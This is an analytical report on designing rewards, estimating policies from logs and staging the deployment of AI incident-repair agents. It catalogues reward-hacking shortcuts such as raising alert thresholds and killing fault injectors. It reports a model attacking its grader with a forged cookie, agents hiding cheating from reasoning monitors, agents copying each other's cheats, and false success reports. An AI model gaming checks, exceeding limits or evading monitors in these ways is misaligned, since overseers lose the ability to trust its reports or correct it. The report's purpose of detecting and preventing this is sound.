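When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's system suggests which repairs ended it. The engineer accepts, modifies or rejects each suggestion, and these responses become gold labels.

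Google also selects incidents for manual review by stratified sampling, which draws separately from each group so that it doesn't miss rare ones. Suppose 95% of incidents are faulty releases and 5% are storage failures. A random sample of 100 would include about five storage failures, whereas a stratified sample could include 50 of each. If the reviewers find that 96% of the bronze labels for releases and 60% of those for storage failures are correct, the overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 94.2%. A designer who saw only that total might trust the labels for storage failures too much.

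Asking engineers while the incident is fresh should produce better labels than asking them weeks later, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that merely looks plausible. If 20% of the suggestions are wrong and engineers miss a quarter of those errors, 5% of the gold labels will be wrong. These would tend to be the program's most convincing mistakes, and an agent built on a similar language model might repeat them and be rewarded for it.

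Even a correct label shows only what an engineer did, such as restarting the leaking checkout service at 3 a.m., not what would have worked better.

### Why past repairs are hard to compare

Comparing the results of different actions across many incidents can mislead, because people choose actions for reasons that also affect the results. For example, *Diviner* (2026) reports that, across several thousand infrastructure incidents, the median time to mitigation was about a third as long when engineers used its investigation agent as when they didn't. It warns that this comparison was observational, so the gap may also reflect differences between the groups in adoption, staffing and the mix of incidents.

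This kind of selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose a cloud provider can reboot an unresponsive server or move its customers' virtual machines to another server. Staff usually reboot when they suspect a software fault and move the virtual machines when they suspect a hardware fault. The invented figures below show the share of incidents that ended within ten minutes.

| Fault | Reboot | Move |
|---|---|---|
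| Software | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hardware | 2 of 10 (20%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| All incidents | 74 of 100 (74%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |

Moving the machines works better for both kinds of fault, yet rebooting has the higher overall success rate because staff use it mostly on the easier incidents. A fair comparison weights each action's success rate for each kind of fault by how common that fault is. Here the two faults are equally common, so rebooting would succeed in 50% of incidents and moving in 75%.

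*Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to real servers at Microsoft. It trained a model on 20,218 incidents from one month, in which a hand-written rule had chosen between the same two actions. One part of the model predicts downtime from the diagnostic signals, a second predicts which action the rule would choose, and a third then estimates how downtime changes when the actual action differs from the predicted one. For example, if servers with certain signals usually get a reboot and have 12 minutes of downtime, but those that the rule happened to move had only 8, moving probably saves about 4 minutes.

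In the raw data, moving was associated with shorter downtime. After the correction, the model estimated that about 25% of all incidents had involved a move when a reboot would have been better, more than three times the share with the opposite mistake. In a randomised production test, average downtime was 53% lower under the new policy (802 incidents) than under the old rule (845 incidents). The model falls back on the old rule when it is too uncertain to choose, in about 2.3% of cases. In a separate test, this fallback reduced interruptions by 18.1% without noticeably changing downtime.

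This is strong evidence that a policy trained on logs can perform much better than the policy that produced them. However, the conditions were favourable because there were only two actions, both were common, and a program had chosen between them using signals that Microsoft recorded.

### Estimating the value of actions not taken

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Sayer*, explain the standard estimate, inverse propensity scoring. If the old policy chose action a in situation x with probability p, and the result had cost c, the estimated cost of a new policy is

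(1/N) × Σ c/p, summed over the incidents where the new policy would also have chosen a.

N is the number of all recorded incidents. Suppose an old policy rolled back the leaking checkout 10% of the time, at random, and restarted it otherwise. Out of 1,000 leaks, about 100 were rolled back, with 10 minutes of outage each. Each rollback counts ten times because its probability was 0.1, so always rolling back gets the correct estimate of 100 × 10 × 10 / 1,000 = 10 minutes.

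Rare actions make this estimate unreliable. The number of rollbacks varies by chance, which gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.9 minutes. If the old policy rolled back only 1% of the time, the standard error would be about 3.1 minutes. If it never rolled back, the log would contain no rollbacks to reweight.

Lécuyer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Azure's policy for unresponsive machines, which decides how many minutes to wait before rebooting. Data from a policy that never waits more than three minutes cannot show whether a machine would have recovered in the fourth. When they used data with such gaps, their estimate of a new policy's cost was off by 9%, and more data did not reduce the error. Three methods that did not correct for the probability of each action also ranked policies in the wrong order.

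Waiting ten minutes also reveals what would have happened after every shorter wait. Lécuyer and colleagues used this in a simulation based on Azure's records, in which the policy waited the full ten minutes in a random 10% of cases. The policy they trained had 14.7% less downtime than always waiting ten minutes, close to the 15.5% reduction possible with complete information. Standard inverse propensity scoring achieved 8.5%. Most repairs do not reveal what the alternatives would have done. For example, restarting a service does not show whether a rollback would have worked.

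Sequences of actions are even harder to evaluate. Lécuyer and colleagues limit their method to independent decisions, but one repair often changes what the next will do. If a new policy agrees with the old one half the time at each step, only one recorded incident in 32 will match it for five steps, and about one in a million for 20. Yang and colleagues therefore used fitted Q-evaluation to choose among their policies before testing them. It learns from recorded steps how much reward the new policy would collect from each state onwards, so whole incidents don't have to match. But it must extrapolate wherever the new policy does something that is rare in the data.

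### When the engineer knew more than the log

All these estimates assume that the log contains every fact that influenced both the choice of action and its result. More precisely, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) requires that whoever acted used only recorded information, plus randomness unrelated to the outcome, such as a coin toss. Microsoft's old rule roughly met this condition, but engineers don't meet it when they rely on a conversation or a hunch that isn't in the log.

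Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 checkout leaks, and in 100 of them the faulty release also contained an urgent security fix. The engineers knew this, so they repaired those 100 releases by hand, with 30 minutes of outage each, and rolled back the other 900, with 10 minutes each. The log does not mention security fixes, so the engineers appear to have chosen a rollback with probability 0.9 in every incident.

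| Policy | Estimated cost per incident | True cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineers did | 12 | 12 |
| Always roll back | 900 × (10 / 0.9) / 1,000 = 10 | 60 |
| Always repair by hand | 100 × (30 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 30 | 30 |

Always rolling back would reopen a security hole in one incident in ten, and the shop counts each reopening as 500 minutes. With this penalty included, the policy's true total is five times that of the engineers' own practice, yet the estimate makes it look better. The reward includes the penalty, but the engineers were careful, so the log contains no incident in which it applied.

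More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Conservative offline learning would not help either, because it discourages actions that are rare in the records, where the rollback is the most common action. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calls evaluation generally impossible when hidden facts can have an unlimited influence. If they affect only one decision in a sequence and the designer can put an upper limit on their influence, the paper's method gives a range for a policy's value.

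Recording the missing facts is better. D'Antonio and Xie have an agent review each incident afterwards and suggest additions to the runbook. Google could similarly use its confirmation step to ask engineers which repairs they had ruled out, and why.

A company can also introduce some randomness deliberately. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose the probabilities of actions during data collection so that later estimates are as accurate as possible. It focuses on online recommendations, where a poor choice does little harm. Azure has done something similar with repairs by waiting the full ten minutes in 35% of its decisions about unresponsive machines.

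For riskier repairs, an engineer could first list the acceptable options, and a program could then pick one at random and record its probability. The engineer's private knowledge would affect the list but not the choice within it, so the results would allow a fair comparison of the listed repairs, though not of the excluded ones. Each exclusion could still provide a pair for preference training, since the engineer rejected that repair before it could do any damage.

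## Shortcuts that a trained agent finds, and how they show

A reward will have gaps whether it comes from prices, outcome checks or engineers' choices, and training moves an agent towards any gap that earns more reward than a real repair. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted it to measure. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, similarly defines it as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

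### Hacking, incompetence and badly chosen rewards

Not every bad repair is a hack. The agent may lack the skill to repair the system, or it may have achieved, without cheating, a goal that the designer should not have set.

| Cause of the bad repair | Example in the checkout incident | Reward | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The agent rolls back the wrong service, and the checkout stays slow | Low | The agent's training or its information |
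| Reward hacking | An agent rewarded for clearing the alert raises the alert threshold | High | The measurement |
| Badly chosen reward | An agent rewarded for fast recovery restarts the service every six hours | High | The goal |

More training usually reduces incompetence, but it entrenches the other two. Both look like success on a chart of rewards during training. A designer can tell them apart by asking whether the measured thing happened. Raising the alert threshold is a hack because the alert was supposed to indicate slow replies, and customers still get them. The second agent's restart does bring the service back in two minutes, so that agent achieved what its reward was meant to measure.

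An agent can do just as much damage through incompetence as by taking a shortcut. In *SRE-Marathon*, one method repaired none of the faults and left about 50% more customer traffic degraded than if nobody had acted.

A false report of success isn't always a hack. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 20 repair tasks on live applications. In an altered version of one task, an outside process restored the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault resolved in 11 of 17 attempts. Each time, a test write had succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned, so the agent was overconfident rather than dishonest. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but a reward based on the agent's report would still have reinforced the careless test.

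For coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes hacking from ordinary test errors by how the agent reached its result. An incomplete test may pass a wrong patch even when the agent debugged legitimately. In a hack, the patch passes because the agent took steps that don't belong in legitimate debugging. To apply this definition, a designer needs a record of the agent's commands as well as its final result.

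### Six shortcuts and their signs

Most of the shortcuts open to a repair agent leave a trace in telemetry that the reward doesn't use.

| Shortcut | Reward that encourages it | Telemetry that reveals it | Change that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert threshold | Payment for a cleared alert | The alert clears while latency stays at 2,400 ms | Make monitoring read-only and score the agent with the original rule |
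| Remove the failing workload | Low error rate, or a high share of healthy services | Completed purchases fall to zero along with the errors | Count successful requests against the traffic that customers send |
| Restart everything | Recovery within a short window | Many services restart together, and memory use climbs again afterwards | Trigger the fault again before paying |
| Buy capacity without limit | Low latency, with no charge for compute | Replicas increase while traffic stays level | Charge for compute or set a ceiling |
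| Escalate every hard case | Success rate among attempted repairs | Escalations concentrate in the hard types of fault | Score every incident and price escalations |
| Stop the fault-injection tool | Disappearance of an injected symptom | The tool stops, and the service recovers with no change to its code or settings | Hide the tool and inject real defects |

*Incident-Arena* is designed to block the first two shortcuts. Its agents read metrics and logs through an interface that cannot change them. After an agent finishes, the benchmark keeps sending fresh traffic for 180 seconds and measures how much of it the application serves properly, so deleting a broken service fails the test. A second check rejects repairs that disable traffic, flush a queue or grant overly broad permissions.

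Triggering the fault again catches many repairs that would otherwise look finished. Fu and colleagues recorded 1,948 failures in 3,000 attempts. In 782 of those failures, the agent's change was in place when it declared the work complete but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Most of these were probably honest mistakes, but rewarding the agent when it declared the work complete could have taught it to repeat them.

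The same experiment shows why capacity needs a limit. In 38 attempts, the agent applied the full correct repair and then raised the size of a database connection pool past its permitted limit. The score did not reward a bigger pool, so this was not reward hacking. A reward for low latency alone would give agents a reason to exceed the limit more often.

If a success rate excludes escalated incidents, an agent can raise it by escalating the hard ones. Suppose an agent repairs 95% of 60 easy incidents and 50% of 40 hard ones. If it attempts them all, its success rate is 77%. If it escalates the hard ones, its success rate rises to 95%, although it repairs 57 incidents instead of 77.

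The last shortcut, disabling the fault injector, exists only in a test system. Clark and colleagues point out that AIOpsLab and ITBench run their fault injectors as identifiable processes, which an agent can find and disable. They also object that MicroRemed's symptoms are artificial and end only when the tool that produces them stops. The same objection applies to six of ITBench's 36 scenarios.

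In such cases, an agent that stops the tool has correctly solved a badly specified task. The reward that Zhang and colleagues used on MicroRemed would give a playbook that stops the tool the full score for success, unless stopping it is on their list of unsafe operations.

SREGym hides its injectors behind a proxy, and *SRE-Marathon* removes the injectors' telemetry from the data that agents see. *SRE-Marathon* also removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so an agent could do nothing and still see every fault disappear. The benchmark therefore credits only actions completed before it removes the fault.

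Its main score has another gap, which an agent could exploit if trained on that score. An agent gets a third of the credit for a fault by filing an incident report that contains at least one of the fault's alerts. The score does not penalize superfluous reports, so an agent could file one for every alert and earn up to 33 of 100 points without diagnosing or repairing anything.

One method, ORBIT, came close to this result in the published tests. With the model Kimi K2.5, it scored 25.6 without correctly locating or repairing a single fault, ranking third among the hand-written runbook and the methods tested on that model. By the end of the runs, it was making about 152 report calls each time the benchmark invoked it. This shows that an agent can score well by reporting alone, but it is not evidence of reward hacking, because ORBIT uses a general-purpose model that nobody had trained on this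 score. Subtracting points for reports that match no fault would remove this shortcut.

### Cases on record

Much of the catalogue is inferred from how the rewards work rather than from watching agents exploit them. Few cases have been observed in IT repair, and the ones below come from tests of existing models, not from training runs.

One shortcut is to restart services, which is enough to pass eight ITBench problems. STRATUS, the operations agent that can undo its failed repairs, solved them this way, and the faults did not return because the injector failed to recognise the restarted copies. STRATUS had no special training, and a restart is a reasonable thing to try, so this case shows a flaw in the benchmark more than a habit of cheating. However, training an agent on that benchmark would reinforce the shortcut.

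In a more alarming case, from an early version of *Incident-Arena*, Fu and colleagues had left out the criteria for submitting a repair, and Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that graded it. The model wrote a program, packed it into a data format that runs code when opened, forged a cookie and sent the package to the grader, which opened it automatically. Fu and colleagues blame how they built the task and say that agents often showed signs of frustration in impossible environments.

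Four language models judged whether agents had tried to cheat on the finished benchmark. An attempt counted as an exploit if the agent devised a strategy to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair, for example by deliberately restoring the system only temporarily. The table covers the 2,272 attempts that no model refused to judge.

| Judge | Suspicious or worse | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
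| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

These figures don't establish the true rate of hacking. GPT-6 Astra found about 73 exploits where the two Claude models found essentially none. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra largely agreed on how to rank attempts by suspiciousness, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but they put an attempt in the same category only 51% of the time. Their scores could help a designer choose which attempts a person should read first, but they are much less suitable as an automatic penalty.

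Work on agent benchmarks more broadly reports higher rates. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 recorded attempts and found reward hacking in 314 (69%). That figure comes from a particular collection of attempts and is weak evidence of how often a repair agent would cheat. Agents usually did legitimate work first and exploited a flaw partway through, so neither inspecting the starting state nor checking the final answer would have caught them. Ordinary logs almost never showed whether an exploit had affected the reward. *BenchShield* recommends checking the environment for exploitable flaws beforehand and recording what happens between the agent and the grader during each run.

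Companies that run operations agents in production have published little that would show whether their agents take shortcuts. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that every production report it found came from the operator that had built the agent, with no independent replication. The report on one of those systems, DualLane, gives a 7.1% rate of errors caused by the agent itself after more than a year, but this figure doesn't separate reward hacking from ordinary mistakes. The absence of reported shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

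### Why better agents may find more shortcuts

*The Verification Horizon* describes removing leaks, such as answers left in the environment, before training coding agents. It warns that this isn't enough, because agents may discover new shortcuts as they improve. Its training system therefore also monitors each attempt and reduces the reward for the steps that match a known high-risk pattern.

Over a long training run, an agent is likely to find even a rare shortcut by chance. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one, the agent has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 3,000 attempts. On a hard fault, that single success can have a large effect. When one attempt in a group of eight passes and the other seven fail, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If the pass came from a shortcut, the shortcut is the only behaviour in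 the group that training reinforces.

A more capable agent can also carry out shortcuts that a weaker one could not, such as the four-step attack on the grader. But an agent that can repair nearly every fault honestly has little to gain from cheating. Whether greater capability leads to more or less cheating depends on how hard the incidents are and how well the designer has protected the check.

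### How many episodes to audit

An audit is a second, more expensive check on a random sample of attempts. Suppose an honest repair passes the ordinary check 70% of the time and a cosmetic change passes 80%. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, training favours the cosmetic change. Now let the designer audit a share *a* of all episodes and score an audited cosmetic pass as −1. The cosmetic change then earns on average

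0.8 × [(1 − a) × 1 + a × (−1)] = 0.8 − 1.6a.

This is below 0.7 when a is above 0.0625, so auditing more than 6.25% of episodes reverses the preference.

The calculation assumes that an audit always detects a cosmetic change and never condemns an honest repair. If it detects a cosmetic change with probability d and wrongly condemns an honest pass with probability f, the audit rate has to exceed

0.1 / (1.6d − 1.4f).

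| Cosmetic changes detected (d) | Honest repairs condemned (f) | Share of episodes to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | More than 6.25% |
| 50% | 0% | More than 12.5% |
| 50% | 10% | More than 15.2% |
| 5% | 0% | No share is enough |

The disagreement among the judges in *Incident-Arena* shows that assuming perfect detection would be risky. If GPT-6 Astra was right about the exploits, an audit by either Claude model would have missed nearly all of them. When the designer injected the fault, triggering it again is a more reliable audit than asking a model.

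A single audit rate can also work on easy faults and fail on hard ones. Suppose honest repair passes only 20% of the time on hard faults, while the cosmetic change still passes 80%. Even with perfect detection, the designer would have to audit more than 37.5% of those episodes to make honest repair the better choice. At a uniform rate of 10%, the cosmetic change earns 0.64 on average, compared with 0.70 for honest repair on easy faults and 0.20 on hard ones. An agent that can distinguish easy faults from hard ones will repair the easy ones properly and make the cosmetic change on the hard ones. The designer should therefore audit hard faults more often.

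A larger penalty can replace some of the audits. If a detected cosmetic pass scores −9 instead of −1, the required audit rate for the hard faults falls from 37.5% to 7.5%. But each false accusation then takes ten points from an honest repair instead of two, which could push the agent towards escalating everything.

An audit rate just above the threshold gives the agent only a weak signal. In the original example, auditing 10% of episodes leaves honest repair ahead by 0.06. The trainer would need roughly 670 attempts of each kind before that gap was twice its standard error.

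Penalties may also teach an agent to hide its shortcuts. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read the reasoning of coding agents and detected their hacking. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning. Training had lowered d in the formula. A designer can watch for this by keeping a separate audit whose results never enter the reward. If the training audit finds fewer cosmetic repairs while the separate audit finds as many as before, the agent has learned to evade the training audit.

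### Cheating that spreads between agents

Repair systems often use several agents that share a record of earlier work, and one agent can pick up a shortcut from another without further training. Vaid tested this in November 2026 with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The tasks were programming problems, not IT repair. Each contained a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's work in the shared record, 4% cheated if they saw only honest work, and 94% did if they saw a cheat marked as accepted. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.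 When an honest teammate gave a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if it came before the system accepted the cheat, and 82% did if it came afterwards. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The closest equivalent in IT repair is a shared incident history in which a restart of the leaking checkout service is labeled "resolved". Other agents may consult that history when the next service runs short of memory. If the results carry over, a team should delay the label until the repair has survived a second trigger, because many agents would keep copying the restart even after the label was corrected. Deleting a rejected repair from the history might work better than marking it as rejected, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

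## Testing a reward before and after deployment

A designer can find many of these shortcuts by inspecting the reward before any agent trains on it. Testing continues through training and deployment. The table lists the steps in order, each with a result that should stop the work until someone finds the cause.

| Step | What to do | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score hand-written repair histories | A repair that engineers reject scores above one they prefer |
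| 2 | Vary the weights | The best repair changes within the range of weights that managers find reasonable |
| 3 | Train several agents from different random starts | The reward rises but a withheld check shows no gain, or the agents learn different repairs |
| 4 | Compare with the controller already in use | The agent misses a margin fixed in advance, or the winner changes under realistic conditions |
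| 5 | Report each operational measure separately | Any measure passes its own limit, even if the total improves |
| 6 | Let the agent recommend repairs but not execute them | It recommends a harmful repair, or its advice usually comes too late to use |
| 7 | Widen its authority in stages | Failed repairs, undone repairs or human overrides pass the limit for that kind of incident |

### Scoring repairs that nobody has carried out

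First, engineers write short histories of good and bad repairs and rank them without seeing their rewards. The designer then computes the reward for each history and compares every pair. Six histories of the checkout leak give 15 pairs. The table shows the penalty under three possible rewards, measured in minutes of outage and excluding compute. These penalties apply if nobody steps in after the agent raises the alert threshold.

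| Repair history over 30 days | Engineers' rank | First hour only | All 30 days | 30 days, plus 500 for a reopened security hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back an ordinary release | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Escalate | 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Double the replicas at each leak | 3 | 3 | 180 | 180 |
| Restart at each leak | 4 | 2 | 240 | 240 |
| Roll back a release with an urgent security fix | 5 | 10 | 10 | 510 |
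| Raise the alert threshold | 6 | 60 | 43,200 | 43,200 |
| **Pairs in the engineers' order** | | **8 of 15** | **11 of 15** | **15 of 15** |

Which history a reward ranks first matters more than how many pairs it gets right, because training moves the agent towards the histories that score highest. The first-hour reward ranks endless restarts first. The 30-day reward gets 11 pairs right, but it gives the dangerous rollback the same score as the safe one. If two engineers disagree about a pair, no reward can satisfy both, so they should settle the question before training starts.

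The second step uses the same histories. All 15 pairs stay in order as long as the penalty for a reopened security hole is above 230 minutes. At 167 minutes, a third of the original figure, the dangerous rollback scores 177 and ranks above both temporary repairs. A well-informed agent would still escalate when it saw a security fix, and would switch to the rollback only if the penalty fell below 20 minutes. If the shop's managers suggest a range of 10 to 1,000 minutes, it includes penalties low enough to cause that switch, so the designer needs a better estimate from them before going on.

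### The version that was tested and the version that runs

Designers should train several agents from different random starts, because one good agent may be luck. They must also decide whether the agent will keep learning after deployment. Khilji and colleagues found that this choice can reverse a result. Their copy of the autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, which updates a table of values while it runs, matched the published results to within 0.36%. A frozen copy had a cost of 608.9, compared with 204.1 for the version that kept learning. With telemetry 10 seconds old, the learning version's cost was 965.1 lower than that of a simple threshold rule, while the frozen version's was 233.7 higher.

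Many operators would prefer a frozen policy because they can review it once and know that it will not change. In this case, they would have approved a controller based on results from a different one. Letting a policy keep learning is also risky, because it can drift away from the behaviour that passed the tests.

### Nine predictions about three controllers

The fourth step needs a fair baseline. Khilji and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters, using three well-known learned controllers: DeepRM (2016), which assigns computing resources to jobs; Decima (2019), which schedules data-processing jobs with interdependent stages; and the Rossi autoscaler.

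Each controller faced three disturbances:

- **Stale telemetry.** The controller sees old measurements. For DeepRM and Rossi the delay was 10 seconds, a figure based on Google's cluster software.
- **A heavier-tailed workload.** A few jobs or requests are far larger than the rest.
- **Distorted observations.** Somebody makes small changes to what the learned policy sees, chosen to mislead it, while the opponent sees the truth.

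This made nine combinations. For each, the researchers recorded in advance the size of the disturbance, the statistical test, and their prediction that the learned controller's performance would degrade more than its opponent's. Both controllers ran on the same 30 random workloads, or for Rossi the same 30 stretches of recorded traffic. Pairing the runs removes most of the variation between easy and hard workloads.

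Seven of the nine predictions failed, but this is little evidence in favor of learned controllers because the test was narrower than the prediction. It compared which controller performed better under the disturbance, without measuring which had lost more performance. DeepRM's lead over a packing heuristic hardly changed, from 24.5 points of average slowdown in normal conditions to 23.6 with distorted observations, and the prediction failed simply because DeepRM was still ahead. The two successful predictions, both about Rossi, are no more informative, because the threshold rule had already beaten Rossi on all 30 windows with no disturbance.

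DeepRM's lead over the heuristic under stale telemetry came largely from the test software. The heuristic's delayed choices were often no longer valid, and the software replaced them with no action in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. When the researchers let the heuristic place the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM's lead shrank by 63%.

### How a lead of 965 became 23

Rossi's lead of 965 cost units was over a threshold rule that came with the simulator. The rule adds capacity when utilisation is above a limit and removes it when utilisation is below. When its readings are out of date, it keeps adding capacity after there is enough, then keeps removing it after there is too little. In the simulation, it swung the number of replicas between the permitted minimum and maximum, and the load repeatedly rose to about three times capacity.

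Kubernetes has a standard autoscaler, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler (HPA), that guards against this. It computes

desired replicas = current replicas × (measured utilisation / target utilisation), rounded up.

With a target of 50%, the HPA scales four replicas at 80% to seven. If a single reading is then 20%, the formula recommends three, but the HPA removes replicas only after its recommendations have stayed lower for 300 seconds. It also ignores deviations of less than 10% from the target. Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent controller and repeated the comparison. A positive number in the table means Rossi had the lower cost.

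| Condition | Rossi against the simulator's rule | Rossi against the HPA equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Telemetry 10 seconds old | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier-tailed workload | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Distorted observations | −91.0 | −36.8 |

With stale telemetry, Rossi's lead is 42 times smaller, though Rossi still won on all 30 windows. The lead also depends on the settings. Rossi won in three of the eight combinations of target and waiting period, by at most 62 units, and those three were among the most cautious.

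In normal conditions, shown in the first row, the simulator's rule did about 54 units better against Rossi than the HPA equivalent. The rule was a weak opponent only when its readings were old. Khilji and colleagues found that it coped with delays of up to 2 seconds and broke down at 5 seconds or more. An operator who tested a new agent against either controller under only one condition could get a misleading result.

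Repair agents are worth testing with stale telemetry too. An agent that reads latency a minute late will still see 2,400 milliseconds just after a restart has fixed the checkout service, and it may restart the service when it is already healthy. The designer should try several delays, because a result at one delay may not hold at another. A simple scheduler beat Decima on 24 of 30 workloads at the smallest delay, but Decima won by a wide margin at the delay the researchers had registered.

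### A published margin that nobody can check

The Decima paper reported a 21% improvement over tuned scheduling rules on a real cluster of 25 machines. The released code includes a simulator but not the cluster experiment or a runnable version of Graphene, one of the strongest schedulers in the paper's simulated comparisons. Khilji and colleagues used this code to train Decima for the full 10,000 rounds. Decima finished jobs 3.0% sooner on average than the best conventional scheduler in the code, which divides the machines among jobs in fixed shares.

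The 3.0% and 21% figures come from comparisons with different schedulers on different test systems, so the smaller figure is not evidence against the larger one. Anyone who wants to verify the 21% would have to rebuild the cluster and retune the competing schedulers.

Khilji and colleagues also wrote a scheduler that always favours the job with the least work left, and Decima beat it in all four conditions. They describe this scheduler as a stronger opponent than the fixed shares, but it seems weaker, because Decima beat it by more in all three disturbed conditions. Decima's lead, in units of completion time, was about 1.8 million over this scheduler and 716,000 over the fixed shares under stale telemetry, about 410,000 and 8,000 with a heavier-tailed workload, and about 150,000 and 2,000 with distorted observations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how Decima would do against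 a good conventional scheduler.

Khilji and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It covers three controllers, two of them from overlapping research groups. The simulators model queues and arrivals but leave out programs competing for the same hardware, very short bursts of traffic and irregular delays in starting work. Khilji and colleagues argue that a comparison between two controllers on the same simulated workload holds regardless of what the simulation omits. That is true for the simulated workload, but in production the missing effects may hurt one controller more than the other. Rossi's controller, for example, reconfigures a service far more often than its rival, so slow or failed changes could hurt it more. The study gives strong reason to choose the controller used for comparison carefully, but it is weak evidence about whether learned repair works, since none of the three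 controllers repairs faults.

The right baseline for a repair agent is the best version of the current runbook or on-call procedure, with the option to escalate if the agent has it. If the shop's runbook restarts the checkout, an engineer could add "roll back if memory starts to climb again" in an afternoon, so beating only the old version does not justify deploying a trained agent.

### One number for each kind of harm

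A total can improve while an important measure gets worse, so the fifth step sets a limit for each measure before the results come in. For a repair agent, the measures would include minutes of outage, failed repairs, changes made, escalations, the time engineers spend on them, and the worst single incident.

Results should also be reported separately for each type of fault. *Diviner*, Meta's investigation agent, found the exact cause in 45% of cases, judged against causes that responders had reviewed. The figure ranged from 55% for infrastructure, hardware and networks to 25% for experiments on live users, and was 30% for memory leaks and similar exhaustion of resources. A shop whose checkout service leaks memory would expect too much of such an agent if it read only the average.

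*Diviner* also uses separate scores for finding the exact cause, pointing responders in a useful direction, and supporting each claim with evidence. On the same harness (the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions), two agent platforms found the exact cause 30% and 31% of the time, but their scores for supported claims were 65% and 74%. A single success rate would hide that difference, which would matter to engineers who have to act on an explanation.

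### Recommendations without the power to act

In the sixth step, the agent sees live incidents but cannot change anything. The designer must choose whether to show its advice to engineers. Hiding it gives a cleaner test, because the advice cannot influence the engineers whose decisions are compared with the agent's. According to Business News This Week, ResolveAI has its agent record what it would have done for each page while the existing on-call rotation continues, and engineers grade the record afterwards. The agent then takes over only the alert rules on which it did well.

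Showing an agent's advice to engineers can help at once, but the advice can also mislead them. Palcuie's *Can Claude Fix Itself?* describes a failure that kept recurring at Anthropic in early 2026. The company's servers store intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. When that store fails, the servers redo the work, and the number of requests on one graph doubles just as errors appear. Each time, Claude said that demand had grown and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. An engineer who knows the system ignores this advice, but a newcomer would probably follow it. Models have improved since then, but showing advice to engineers is meant to catch repeated mistakes like this before an agent can buy servers itself.

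The length of the trial should depend on the highest acceptable rate of harmful recommendations. If an agent makes harmful recommendations in 1% of incidents, the chance of seeing none in 300 incidents is about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 incidents without one are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. Thirty such incidents rule out only rates above about 10%.

D'Antonio and Xie's recommendation-only agent at Amazon Web Services handled 232 tickets in 17 weeks. At that pace, it would take about 22 weeks to handle 300 tickets, and more than four years to handle 300 for a fault that accounts for a tenth of all tickets. For rare faults, a designer has to supplement the real cases with injected faults or accept weaker evidence.

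D'Antonio and Xie's study also shows the danger of choosing a noisy measure. In the first phase, the weekly average time to resolve an automated alarm ranged from under one day to almost 13. They saw a downward trend after the third week, but the average for the whole phase works out to 4.2 days, compared with 4.7 in the second phase, after they had extended the agent. Because the study had no comparison group and used an older model, these figures are not evidence of either harm or benefit. They regret not measuring time to diagnosis, which such an agent can affect much more directly.

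Advice has to arrive in time to be useful. Meta's agent took a median of 7 minutes to offer a first useful hypothesis and about 15 minutes to reach a conclusion. *Diviner* notes that an experienced responder may be faster on familiar faults. Meta now starts many investigations from earlier, more sensitive alerts, and the agent's output arrived a median of roughly half an hour sooner as a result.

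A trial in which the agent only recommends repairs cannot show how the recommendations that engineers ignored would have turned out. Estimates from past logs help only when the logs include the reasons for each choice.

### Five levels of authority

For the last step, Papapanagiotou and colleagues attach a condition to each level of the scale on which Google grades its agents' independence.

| Level | The agent's authority | Condition for reaching it |
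|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | None | None |
| 1, assisted | Investigates and suggests | Tools for automatic investigation exist and engineers use them |
| 2, partial | Carries out approved repairs | Confidence that it proposes the right repairs, and a safe way to execute them |
| 3, high | Acts alone in well-defined cases | A sustained, statistically significant record against repairs that experts have verified, plus strong technical controls |
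| 4, full | Handles the whole incident | The ability to resolve incidents that need several steps nobody laid out in advance |

Google's AI Operator works at level 2 for critical operations and level 3 for minor incidents. Moving from level 2 to level 3 is the hardest step because people no longer check each repair beforehand. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the success rates that Google requires.

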